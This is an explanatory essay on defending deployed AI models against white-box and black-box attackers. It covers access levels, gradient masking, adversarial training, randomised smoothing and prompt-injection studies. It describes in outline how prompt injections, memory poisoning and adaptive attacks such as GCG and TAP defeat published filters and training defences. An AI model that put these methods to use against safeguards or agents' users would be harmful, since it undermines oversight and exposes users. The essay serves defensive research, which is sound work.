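# Can one defence protect a deployed AI model against both white-box and black-box attackers?

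## What access can an attacker have to a deployed model?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that is in use, for example to answer questions in a chat window, sort a company's email or write code. People attack such models to get help that the model should refuse to give, to turn the model against its own users, or to copy it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Researchers call someone who can see only the model's replies, such as a person typing into a chat window, a black-box attacker, and someone who has the model's weights on a private machine a white-box attacker. The weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A defence that works well against one kind of attacker may do little against the other, so a company that runs or releases a model has to consider which attackers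 it faces before it chooses its defences.

### Attacks on a model in use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a common vocabulary in its taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks first by timing. In a training-time attack, the attacker tampers with the data, code or parameters while the developer is still building the model. For example, an attacker might buy a web domain that a training dataset links to and change its content. A deployment-time attack begins once the model is finished and in use. A backdoor attack needs both stages because the attacker plants a trigger during training and later shows it to the finished model.

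Some deployment-time attackers alter an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, as researchers did when they made image models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model works against its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and attribute it to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. Model extraction means copying a model, or part of it, by studying its answers to many queries. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data, such as private contact details or passages from newspaper articles.

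### White, grey and black boxes

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers as white-box, black-box or grey-box by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the architecture (the model's layout) and the hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose). Vassilev and colleagues concede that this assumes a lot, but justify it as a test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send the model queries. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, since the attacker uses only the interfaces that ordinary customers use. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between. For example, one might know the architecture but not the parameters, while another might know the parameters but not the training data.

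Developers who release a model's weights often keep the training data to themselves, so under a strict reading of the definition, someone who downloads such a model is only a grey-box attacker. In ordinary usage, though, access to the architecture and weights is enough to count as white-box. Vassilev and colleagues themselves write of "ready white-box access" to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which recasts attacks on AI as the formal games of cryptography, also lists training data among the things a white-box attacker can access, yet gives the open Llama and DeepSeek models as typical white-box cases. It leaves grey-box attackers out of its games.

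A more troublesome ambiguity is whether the boxes describe knowledge or access. The security researcher Alex Vakulov, in Communications of the ACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, sorts attackers by the access they have gained, so that a white-box attacker may also tamper with the model. NIST's taxonomy treats what an attacker controls as a separate matter from what an attacker knows, and for generative models it lists four kinds of control:

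- Training data control is the ability to insert or change training examples, and belongs to poisoning.
- Query access is the ability to send the model requests. It can be richer or poorer, depending on whether replies come with probabilities and how far the user can adjust the generation settings.
- Resource control is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.
- Model control is the ability to change the parameters, through a fine-tuning service or because the weights are public.

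Knowledge of a model's parameters and control over them are often separate. A customer of a fine-tuning service changes parameters without seeing them. Someone who has inspected every weight of an open model still cannot alter the copy that a company serves.

### A ladder of access

Taken together, knowledge and control give six levels that cover most real cases.

| Level of access | What the attacker can do | Where it arises |
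|---|---|---|
| Injected content only | Place text where the model will read it | An assistant that browses the web or reads email for someone else |
| Text in and out | Send requests and read replies | A commercial chatbot |
| Output scores | Also read the probabilities behind a reply | A model on standard open-source serving software |
| Fine-tuning service | Train a private version on chosen examples | Google's tuning service for its Gemini models |
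| Knowledge of the weights | Study an exact copy, then attack the served model | An open-weight model that a company hosts for its customers |
| Possession of the weights | Run and alter a private copy | An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine |

An attacker with the least access never addresses the model directly. The usual target is an agent, a model that plans and acts through tools such as browsers and file systems. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a doctored document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Attackers can also hide instructions in the description of a tool that the agent connects to. Chu cites ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in a browser extension for Anthropic's Claude, as one sign that the danger is no longer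 confined to the laboratory. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools need only black-box access, while persistent backdoors often need more.

Some attackers can only send text to the model and read its replies, as any ordinary customer can. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the testers attacked three Anthropic models through a standard API, the interface through which programs send a model requests. They could not see the models' weights, scores or internal state. A black-box attacker may still be well equipped, and these testers generated their attacks with an uncensored open-weight language model that they ran themselves.

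Some services return probabilities along with text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each candidate a probability, which the service can pass on as a "logprob", the natural logarithm of that probability. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), Gemini classifies the sentiment of a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" scored −0.0214, a probability of about 98%, and "Positive" scored −4.8219, or about 0.8%. Such scores help an attacker because two refusals can look identical as text even when one attempt came much closer to succeeding. With the scores, the attacker can see which changes help.

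*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns attacks that work out whether a given record was in a model's fine-tuning data, calls this level "score-based black-box" access. It notes that standard serving software such as vLLM can return the scores. The scores are harder to get from newer closed models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer, J_Kvt, asked where they had gone and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* rules them out whenever a model is reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off. Neither notice mentions attackers, so the change may have nothing to do with security.

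A fine-tuning service gives customers more access, because they supply examples and the provider adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples for a tuning job on Gemini 2.5 models. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, the reinforcement learning version of the service places the tuned model at an endpoint (an address for requests) in the customer's project. The customer can use the new model without receiving its weights. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned in January 2024 that when customers can fine-tune a closed model, its risk is much closer to that of an open model than the word "closed" suggests.

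In May 2026, OpenAI stopped organisations new to fine-tuning from starting jobs, and it will stop its remaining active customers from doing so on January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines Lab, however, opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to general use in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025).

An attacker can know the weights when a company serves an open-weight model to its customers. Google's *End-to-end guide*, for example, shows developers how to fine-tune the open-weight Gemma 4 and serve it from Google's cloud. An attacker can download Gemma 4, develop attacks on the copy and try them on the served version. If the company has fine-tuned the model first, the attacker knows the original weights but not the adjusted ones, so their access falls somewhere between this level and the ones below. *Systematic Evaluation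 of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) treats open-weight models behind an endpoint as black boxes and calls this the realistic case. It is realistic for an attacker who does not know which model is behind the endpoint or has not downloaded it.

An attacker with the most access has a running copy of the model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), when Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, it put the full weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and also offered Inkling for fine-tuning on Tinker. An attacker might also steal the weights of a closed model.

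These levels of access are only roughly ordered. A customer who can fine-tune a model may not see its output scores, and an attacker who plants text on a web page may never see the model's reply. Experiments are needed to measure how much each level affects an attacker's chances.

### Knowing the weights and holding a copy

Inkling's weights are available at both of the highest levels of access, through Tinker and as a download. An attacker targeting the version on Tinker can study the download for as long as they like, but they must still send every request to the company's servers, where the company can inspect the request, record it and close the account. An attacker who runs the download on their own hardware sends the company nothing, so the company can't monitor the requests, and no filter screens them unless the attacker installs one.

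The legal terms also depend on the type of access. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who downloads or uses the weights, and people who use them through Tinker must also accept Tinker's terms of service. The company cannot directly see whether someone running the weights privately follows the policy.

The access an attacker needs depends on their aim. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can get them from a private copy of the model, without using the developer's service. But hijacking another person's assistant requires going through the service, even for an attacker who knows the weights, because the victim's email and files are connected to the served model. Defenders need to know whether an attack will pass through their systems, and they can't tell this from the label "white-box".

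### What the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker can know a model well but know nothing about its defences. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) built a defence that inserts punctuation marks at chosen places in a user's prompt to break up jailbreaks. They described three attackers who might face it. A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks for the undefended model, without knowing that a defence is in place. A defence-aware attacker knows that some defence of this kind is active, but not its particular rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can adapt the attack to the model and defence together.

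Researchers usually call this last, fully informed attacker "adaptive". The AlcaTRAz experiments covered 33 open-weight models and 22 types of jailbreak, but they used fixed attacks, so they tested the defence only against the unaware attacker. Reš and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is independent of their access to the model. An attacker may have all the weights of an open model without knowing which filter a company has put in front of it, or may know a published filter thoroughly but nothing about the model behind it. In NIST's definition, Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge. If a paper uses "white-box" more loosely, to mean knowledge of the architecture and weights alone, its attacker may never have adapted to the defence, and a good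 result is then much weaker evidence for the defence than it appears.

### Four families of defence

Validation means checking each input, output or proposed action before letting it through. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers that check for cyber and biology misuse while its GPT-5.6 models generate a reply, and may pause the reply for several seconds while the classifiers review it.

Monitoring means looking for attacks across many requests, sessions or accounts, and responding to them, for example by banning a user. OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to send a stable identifier for each end user, which makes it possible to link requests from the same person.

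Access control determines who may use the model, how much they may use it, what outputs they get, and who can reach the weights. It includes query limits and special tiers such as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which OpenAI's *Changelog* describes as open to approved security defenders.

Model-level defences change the model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests or removing dangerous material from its training data. A copy of the weights includes these changes but not the other three families of defence, which stay with the developer.

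## Does a defence that stops a white-box attacker also stop a black-box one?

In principle it does. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that holds against every white-box attack also holds against every black-box one. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss only white-box tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They add that a defence that stops black-box attacks may not stop white-box ones. In practice, several defences have passed white-box tests and then failed against attackers who never looked at the weights. These failures don't contradict the argument, since a white-box attacker could have used the same attacks, but they show that passing a weak white-box test is not enough.

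### The inclusion argument

Call a complete plan of attack a strategy: which inputs to send, in what order, and how to adjust them to the replies. Let B be the set of strategies open to a black-box attacker, W the set open to a white-box attacker, and p(s) the success rate of strategy s against the defended system. Every strategy in B is also in W, and the largest value in a set cannot be smaller than the largest value in a part of it. So

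max p(s) over W ≥ max p(s) over B

If no white-box strategy succeeds more than 5% of the time, no black-box strategy does either.

Stopping a white-box attacker guarantees stopping a black-box one only if both have the same goal, allowed inputs, budget and target system. Suppose a company tests whether someone with the weights can get malware past its detector. That test doesn't measure whether a black-box attacker could make the detector block a rival's harmless program. Similarly, researchers usually test image classifiers against small changes, for example at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale for each colour value of each pixel. A model may withstand every such change and still fail when someone who knows nothing about it sends a rotated photograph.

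With a larger budget, a black-box attacker may well succeed where a white-box tester fails, for example by sending queries for a month when the tester gives up after an hour. A white-box attacker also needs to be able to query the deployed model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model but has no account with the company hosting it can't send queries to the hosted version, as any customer can. And testing a bare model doesn't guarantee that an email assistant built on it will resist attack, because strangers can write to the assistant.

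When the conditions hold, knowing the weights can help an attacker a great deal. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested two small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used a white-box attack and a black-box attack that relied on the classifier's output scores. Both attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps. An ordinary classifier got 93.07% of the images right without an attack, 42.67% under the black-box attack and 2.25% under the white-box attack. The other classifier had been trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial images). It got 82.60% right without an attack, 81.32% under the black-box attack and 51.59% under the white-box attack. Anyone who had tested this second classifier with only the black-box attack would have concluded that attacks barely reduced its accuracy.

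### Gradient masking

Testers can't try every white-box strategy, so they run a few attacks and report the best result. That result is only a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could achieve. If the testers miss the strongest strategy, a black-box attack can outperform every white-box attack they tried.

Most white-box tests of image classifiers depend on gradients. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each colour value in the image, which show how the model's error would change if that value went slightly up or down. An attacker with the weights can calculate these slopes and use them to search for an adversarial image, a slightly changed copy that the model gets wrong. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the slopes useless for this search but leaves adversarial images as close to the originals as before.

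*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide the slope an attacker follows. It may include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so the slope differs each time. Or it may pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large.

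Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions each defence's developers had set. Used alone, the six kept 0% to 9% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below the claimed level.

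One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' white-box attack. Adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so 80% was not the true worst case. An attack designed around the encoding cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

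The warning was there in the developers' own results. Athalye and colleagues list it among five signs of masking:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks that take a single step beat attacks that take many.
- Random search finds adversarial images that the gradient search missed.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

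A defence can mask gradients without showing these signs, but researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing it is not conclusive. They were writing about defences that inject random noise into the network, which were popular at the time.

A masked defence may still help against attackers who don't have the weights. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls much of the reported progress on white-box robustness illusory, but credits other work with real progress against black-box attacks. A masked defence's white-box score is worthless, so the defence needs a separate black-box test.

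A white-box test can miss weaknesses that a black-box attack would find, and a simple fix is to include black-box attacks in the test. Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting a model as fooled on an image if any of the attacks succeeds. If two attacks each fool a model on half of the images, but on different halves, the model's accuracy against an attacker who can use both is zero, not 50%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, follows this approach with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks that do better.

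### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* error small, where the worst case ranges over all the changes an attacker may make:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ; y; F_θ) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, F_θ the model with weights θ, and ℓ the error. E is the average over training examples, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and ε is the most that any colour value may change. In each round of training, the developer attacks the current model to find a δ that causes a large error (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered image correctly (the outer minimum). This is slow because making a single adversarial image takes dozens of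 passes through the network, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

The search for δ uses the weights, so the model trains against a white-box attacker from the start. The results have lasted, though they are far from perfect. On the *RobustBench* CIFAR-10 leaderboard, kept by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the best model classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack with ε = 8/255. An undefended model scores 94.78% and 0.00%. Attackers can still make the best model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

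Progress has also slowed. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that the best model from 2020 on the same leaderboard scored 65.87% under attack, and that the newest entries date from 2024. Bunzel's subject is the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training. Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would have been without this training, so Bunzel looked up or approximated that figure for 184 of the 186 models on the leaderboard.

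| Images and largest change | Best robust model, no attack | Same model, under attack | Average accuracy lost to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 8.52 points |

The last column averages over all the models for each set of images, including old ones, so the best recent models probably lose less. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related network for comparison. Counting only the exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 13.96 points and the other two losses hardly change. These are large losses for a company whose product depends on accuracy, particularly if few of its users are attackers.

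The protection also doesn't extend far beyond the changes the model trained on. Croce and colleagues showed that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is a bad case, since adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of image corruption they used. But an attacker can add fog without knowing anything about the model, and the white-box result doesn't cover images changed in this way.

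### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes without a guarantee. A failed attack on such a model shows only that this particular attack failed. Randomised smoothing provides a provable guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier f, add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, let f label each copy and return the most common label.

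Suppose that f gives the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve: 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

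R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which each run from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a length of 0.64 could change one value by about 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by about 16 steps each. If f were more confident, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius would grow to about 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst possible f. With two classes, shifting the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some may cross into the other class. Among all classifiers that give the original label with probability pA before the shift, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. It still gives the original label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the original label with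 about 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, so it loses its majority. Because the calculation already assumes the worst f, knowing the real one doesn't help an attacker within the radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that pA and pB alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer shift some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its answer.

Randomness alone does not provide this protection. One of the nine defences from 2018 resized and padded each image at random, and kept 32.8% accuracy in its developers' strongest test. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero. Smoothing adds a vote over many noisy copies of the image and a proof about how far that vote can move.

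Smoothing lowers accuracy because f has to classify noisy images, and a larger radius usually needs more noise. Later methods lose less accuracy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use an image-generating model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it, and they train the classifier on cases where the cleaning goes badly wrong. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each method classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius, and ordinary accuracy in brackets.

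| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so they could easily be several points out, but they are still a big improvement. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies to certify each image. Because the method estimates pA and pB from samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set.

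The guaranteed changes are also small compared with those the leaderboard allows. For ImageNet, RobustBench lets an attacker move every value by 4/255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes a change of length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

### Why neither defence carries over to text

Adversarial training and smoothing both need a precise definition of what the attacker may send and what counts as a failure. Image classification has both definitions but chatbots have neither, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Researchers let a chatbot's attacker type anything, and the attack succeeds if it gets a harmful answer, but people can disagree about whether a given answer is harmful.

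A smoothing certificate for a prompt might guarantee that the model still refuses after an attacker changes any three words. But an attacker who wants the same information can also write an entirely new prompt, make up a story around the request or spread it over several messages. All of these lie outside the certificate's radius, and a radius wide enough to include them would also include many harmless prompts that the model should answer.

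Adversarial training requires finding the worst-case input, but for language models there is no agreed error to maximise and no bounded set of inputs to search. Even with a crude proxy for the error, such as whether the model starts its reply by agreeing to help, the search is hard because text cannot change by tiny amounts. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still found worse cases by hand than automated methods did. Developers therefore train language models on attacks that have already worked, which gives no assurance that the models will resist new ones. Early tests of several such defences overestimated their robustness.

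White-box attacks now also include changing the model's weights. In the image work, attackers could only read the weights, since they would gain nothing by damaging their own copy of a classifier. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model does have a reason to alter a private copy, and neither the min-max objective nor the radius R covers changes to the weights.

Rando and colleagues report that some researchers are more hopeful. They argue that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, because a classifier must be able to give every label in the right context, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour in all contexts. They may be right about behaviour that is never acceptable, but much of what an attacker wants is acceptable in some settings, so the model still has to judge context.

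The inclusion argument applies to text as much as to images, but for text there is no known way to find the maximum over W, or even a useful upper bound on it. A low success rate in a white-box test of a chatbot may therefore mean either that the defence is good or that the testers' attacks were weak, and it is hard to tell which.

### Should testers assume the worst case?

White-box tests are hard to do well, and they may not be worth doing for a system whose attackers will never see the weights. Eykholt and colleagues think the field has gone badly wrong by holding defences to an almost impossible standard and attacks to hardly any. Researchers expect a defence to protect an isolated model from an attacker who knows everything and can query it without limit, they argue, but a deployed model is one part of a larger system with logins, logs and staff. They counted 21 papers on such attacks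 at two leading security conferences in 2023, and four on defences.

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags staff who look at patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has white-box access to the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues point out that one week's log held about 82,500 entries, and a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would know about 140 of them. A member of the technical staff might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector.

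They also cite a study by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues of a working phishing detector. Some of the detector's inputs were adversarial, but phishers had made them by blurring or cropping images and misspelling words, not by using methods from the research literature.

This is a fair complaint about many attack papers, but it is a less convincing reason to stop testing against informed attackers, because outsiders can sometimes get inside information. Eykholt and colleagues describe four real or demonstrated attacks. In two of them, the attacker started without white-box access, but information leaked that was meant to stay private. A badly configured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and an attacker could have used them to obtain its model. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its spam model's scores in the headers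 of the emails it scanned, and researchers used them to build a copy of the model and attack that.

The standard reply is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Carlini and colleagues applied it to machine learning five years before Eykholt's paper. They allow a defence to rely on a secret as long as the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Random noise drawn afresh for each query meets these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

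By these criteria, a model's weights make a poor secret. A company can replace a leaked password in seconds, but it must train a new model to replace leaked weights. Queries also reveal information about the weights, and researchers have used them to recover one layer of commercial language models. A company may have good reasons to keep its weights private, but it should know how well its other defences would work if the weights leaked.

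The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues accept that testing a spam filter against outsiders requires different methods from measuring a self-driving car's worst case, and they expect every test to set reasonable limits on the attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses Kerckhoffs' principle to defend white-box testing of language models, but treats tests with an unconstrained attacker as sanity checks, because such an attacker can get past almost any defence.

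Kerckhoffs' principle also concerns only what an attacker knows, not what an attacker can do. Eykholt and colleagues object mainly to the unlimited, unmonitored queries that researchers grant attackers, and a defender can restrict those. Athalye and colleagues had called it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing power artificially. That is right for calculations on the attacker's own machine, but a company controls the queries to its server. So a tester can assume that the attacker knows every rule in the system and still require each request to go through it.

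In a small test, Eykholt and colleagues put a detector in front of their adversarially trained classifier to look for suspiciously similar queries among the last 50. An attacker who took no precautions fooled the classifier undetected in 7 of 100 trials. An attacker who suspected a detector and sent 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts succeeded in 25. They report that with longer gaps the attacker nearly always succeeded, but needed many more queries. They conclude that detection may only slow an attacker down, and acknowledge that it doesn't stop someone who uses innocent-looking queries to build a copy of the model and prepares the attack offline.

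## How much weaker is an attacker who cannot see the weights?

Current evidence suggests that hiding a language model's weights does little to stop an attacker finding prompts that work against it, but much more to stop them removing its defences. Researchers have measured the gap by comparing success rates at a similar budget and by timing how long an expert takes to succeed. Few changed only the attacker's access, so the figures may partly reflect other differences.

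An attacker who cannot see an image classifier's weights can be much weaker than one who can, as Eykholt and colleagues showed in a test on CIFAR-10. Seeing the weights has helped attackers much less against language models.

### Gradients help little with text

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They tested prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated setting where an agent handles email, bank transfers, travel bookings and workplace chat for a user. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as sending a particular email, and a program checks whether it did. They used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks.

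The white-box attacker used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The black-box attacker used TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which a second language model writes injections and revises them based on the agent's responses. The table gives success rates on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and the average computing time for one run of each attack.

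| Injection written for | White-box (GCG) | Black-box (TAP) |
|---|---|---|
| One known task | 23.0%, 1.5 hours | 44.6%, 0.6 hours |
| Many tasks at once | 24.1%, 21.9 hours | 45.2%, 2.4 hours |

Having the weights can't have been a handicap, since anyone who has them can also run TAP. GCG made poor use of them. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradients with random choices and left the rest of GCG unchanged, its success rate on two of the four groups of tasks was about 33%, compared with about 25% with gradients. The gradient may reveal little about the effect of swapping one word for another, because it describes small changes around the starting point and a swap is a large change.

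The choice of model to write the injections mattered more than access to the weights. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote the injections, but only 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. The white-box attacker succeeded 24.1% of the time. If Hofer and colleagues had tested TAP only with GPT-5-mini on many tasks at once, they would have concluded that seeing the weights more than doubles an attacker's chances.

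### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The agents in that comparison had no added defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, later at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The reported attack success rate for most of these defences had been near zero.

The defences were of four types:

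- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
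- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

Nasr and colleagues defined three levels of access: full knowledge of the model including its gradients, queries that return output scores, and queries that return only the finished output. They used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to favour attacks that scored well. The third used a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

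The appendices state what access each automated attack had. The search results in the table are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, whose figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Type | What the automated attacker used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Replies and tool calls | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Replies and tool calls | 95% |
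| RPO | Prompting | Gradients | 96% |
| RPO | Prompting | Output scores | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Output scores | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Output scores | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Replies and tool calls | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Replies, tool calls and the filter's score | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Replies, tool calls and the filter's score | 94% |
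| Model Armor | Filter | Replies, tool calls and the filter's score | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Replies, tool calls and the filter's score | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Output scores | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Replies and tool calls | 76% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | The same, plus full knowledge of the defence | 95% |

Ten of the twelve defences let through at least 90% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with each other, because they used each defence's original test and those tests differ. For example, Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy at the attacker's chosen task, while Circuit Breakers' is the share of harmful requests that got through. Comparisons within a single defence are safer, and two of them concern the attacker's access.

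On RPO, the attacker without gradients succeeded slightly more often than the attacker with them (98% against 96%). This is weak evidence that hiding the weights makes no difference. The attacker without gradients used reinforcement learning and relied partly on the probability that the model gave to a harmful reply, so it needed output scores, which many commercial services no longer provide. Both success rates are also so close to 100% that they could hide a difference in strength between the attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave all their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so one attack may have needed far less computing power than the other.

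Against MELON, the attacker's success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked. The attacker did not use the weights in either case. In this example, at least, the attacker had been limited by not knowing the defence's design, which attackers can read in a published paper.

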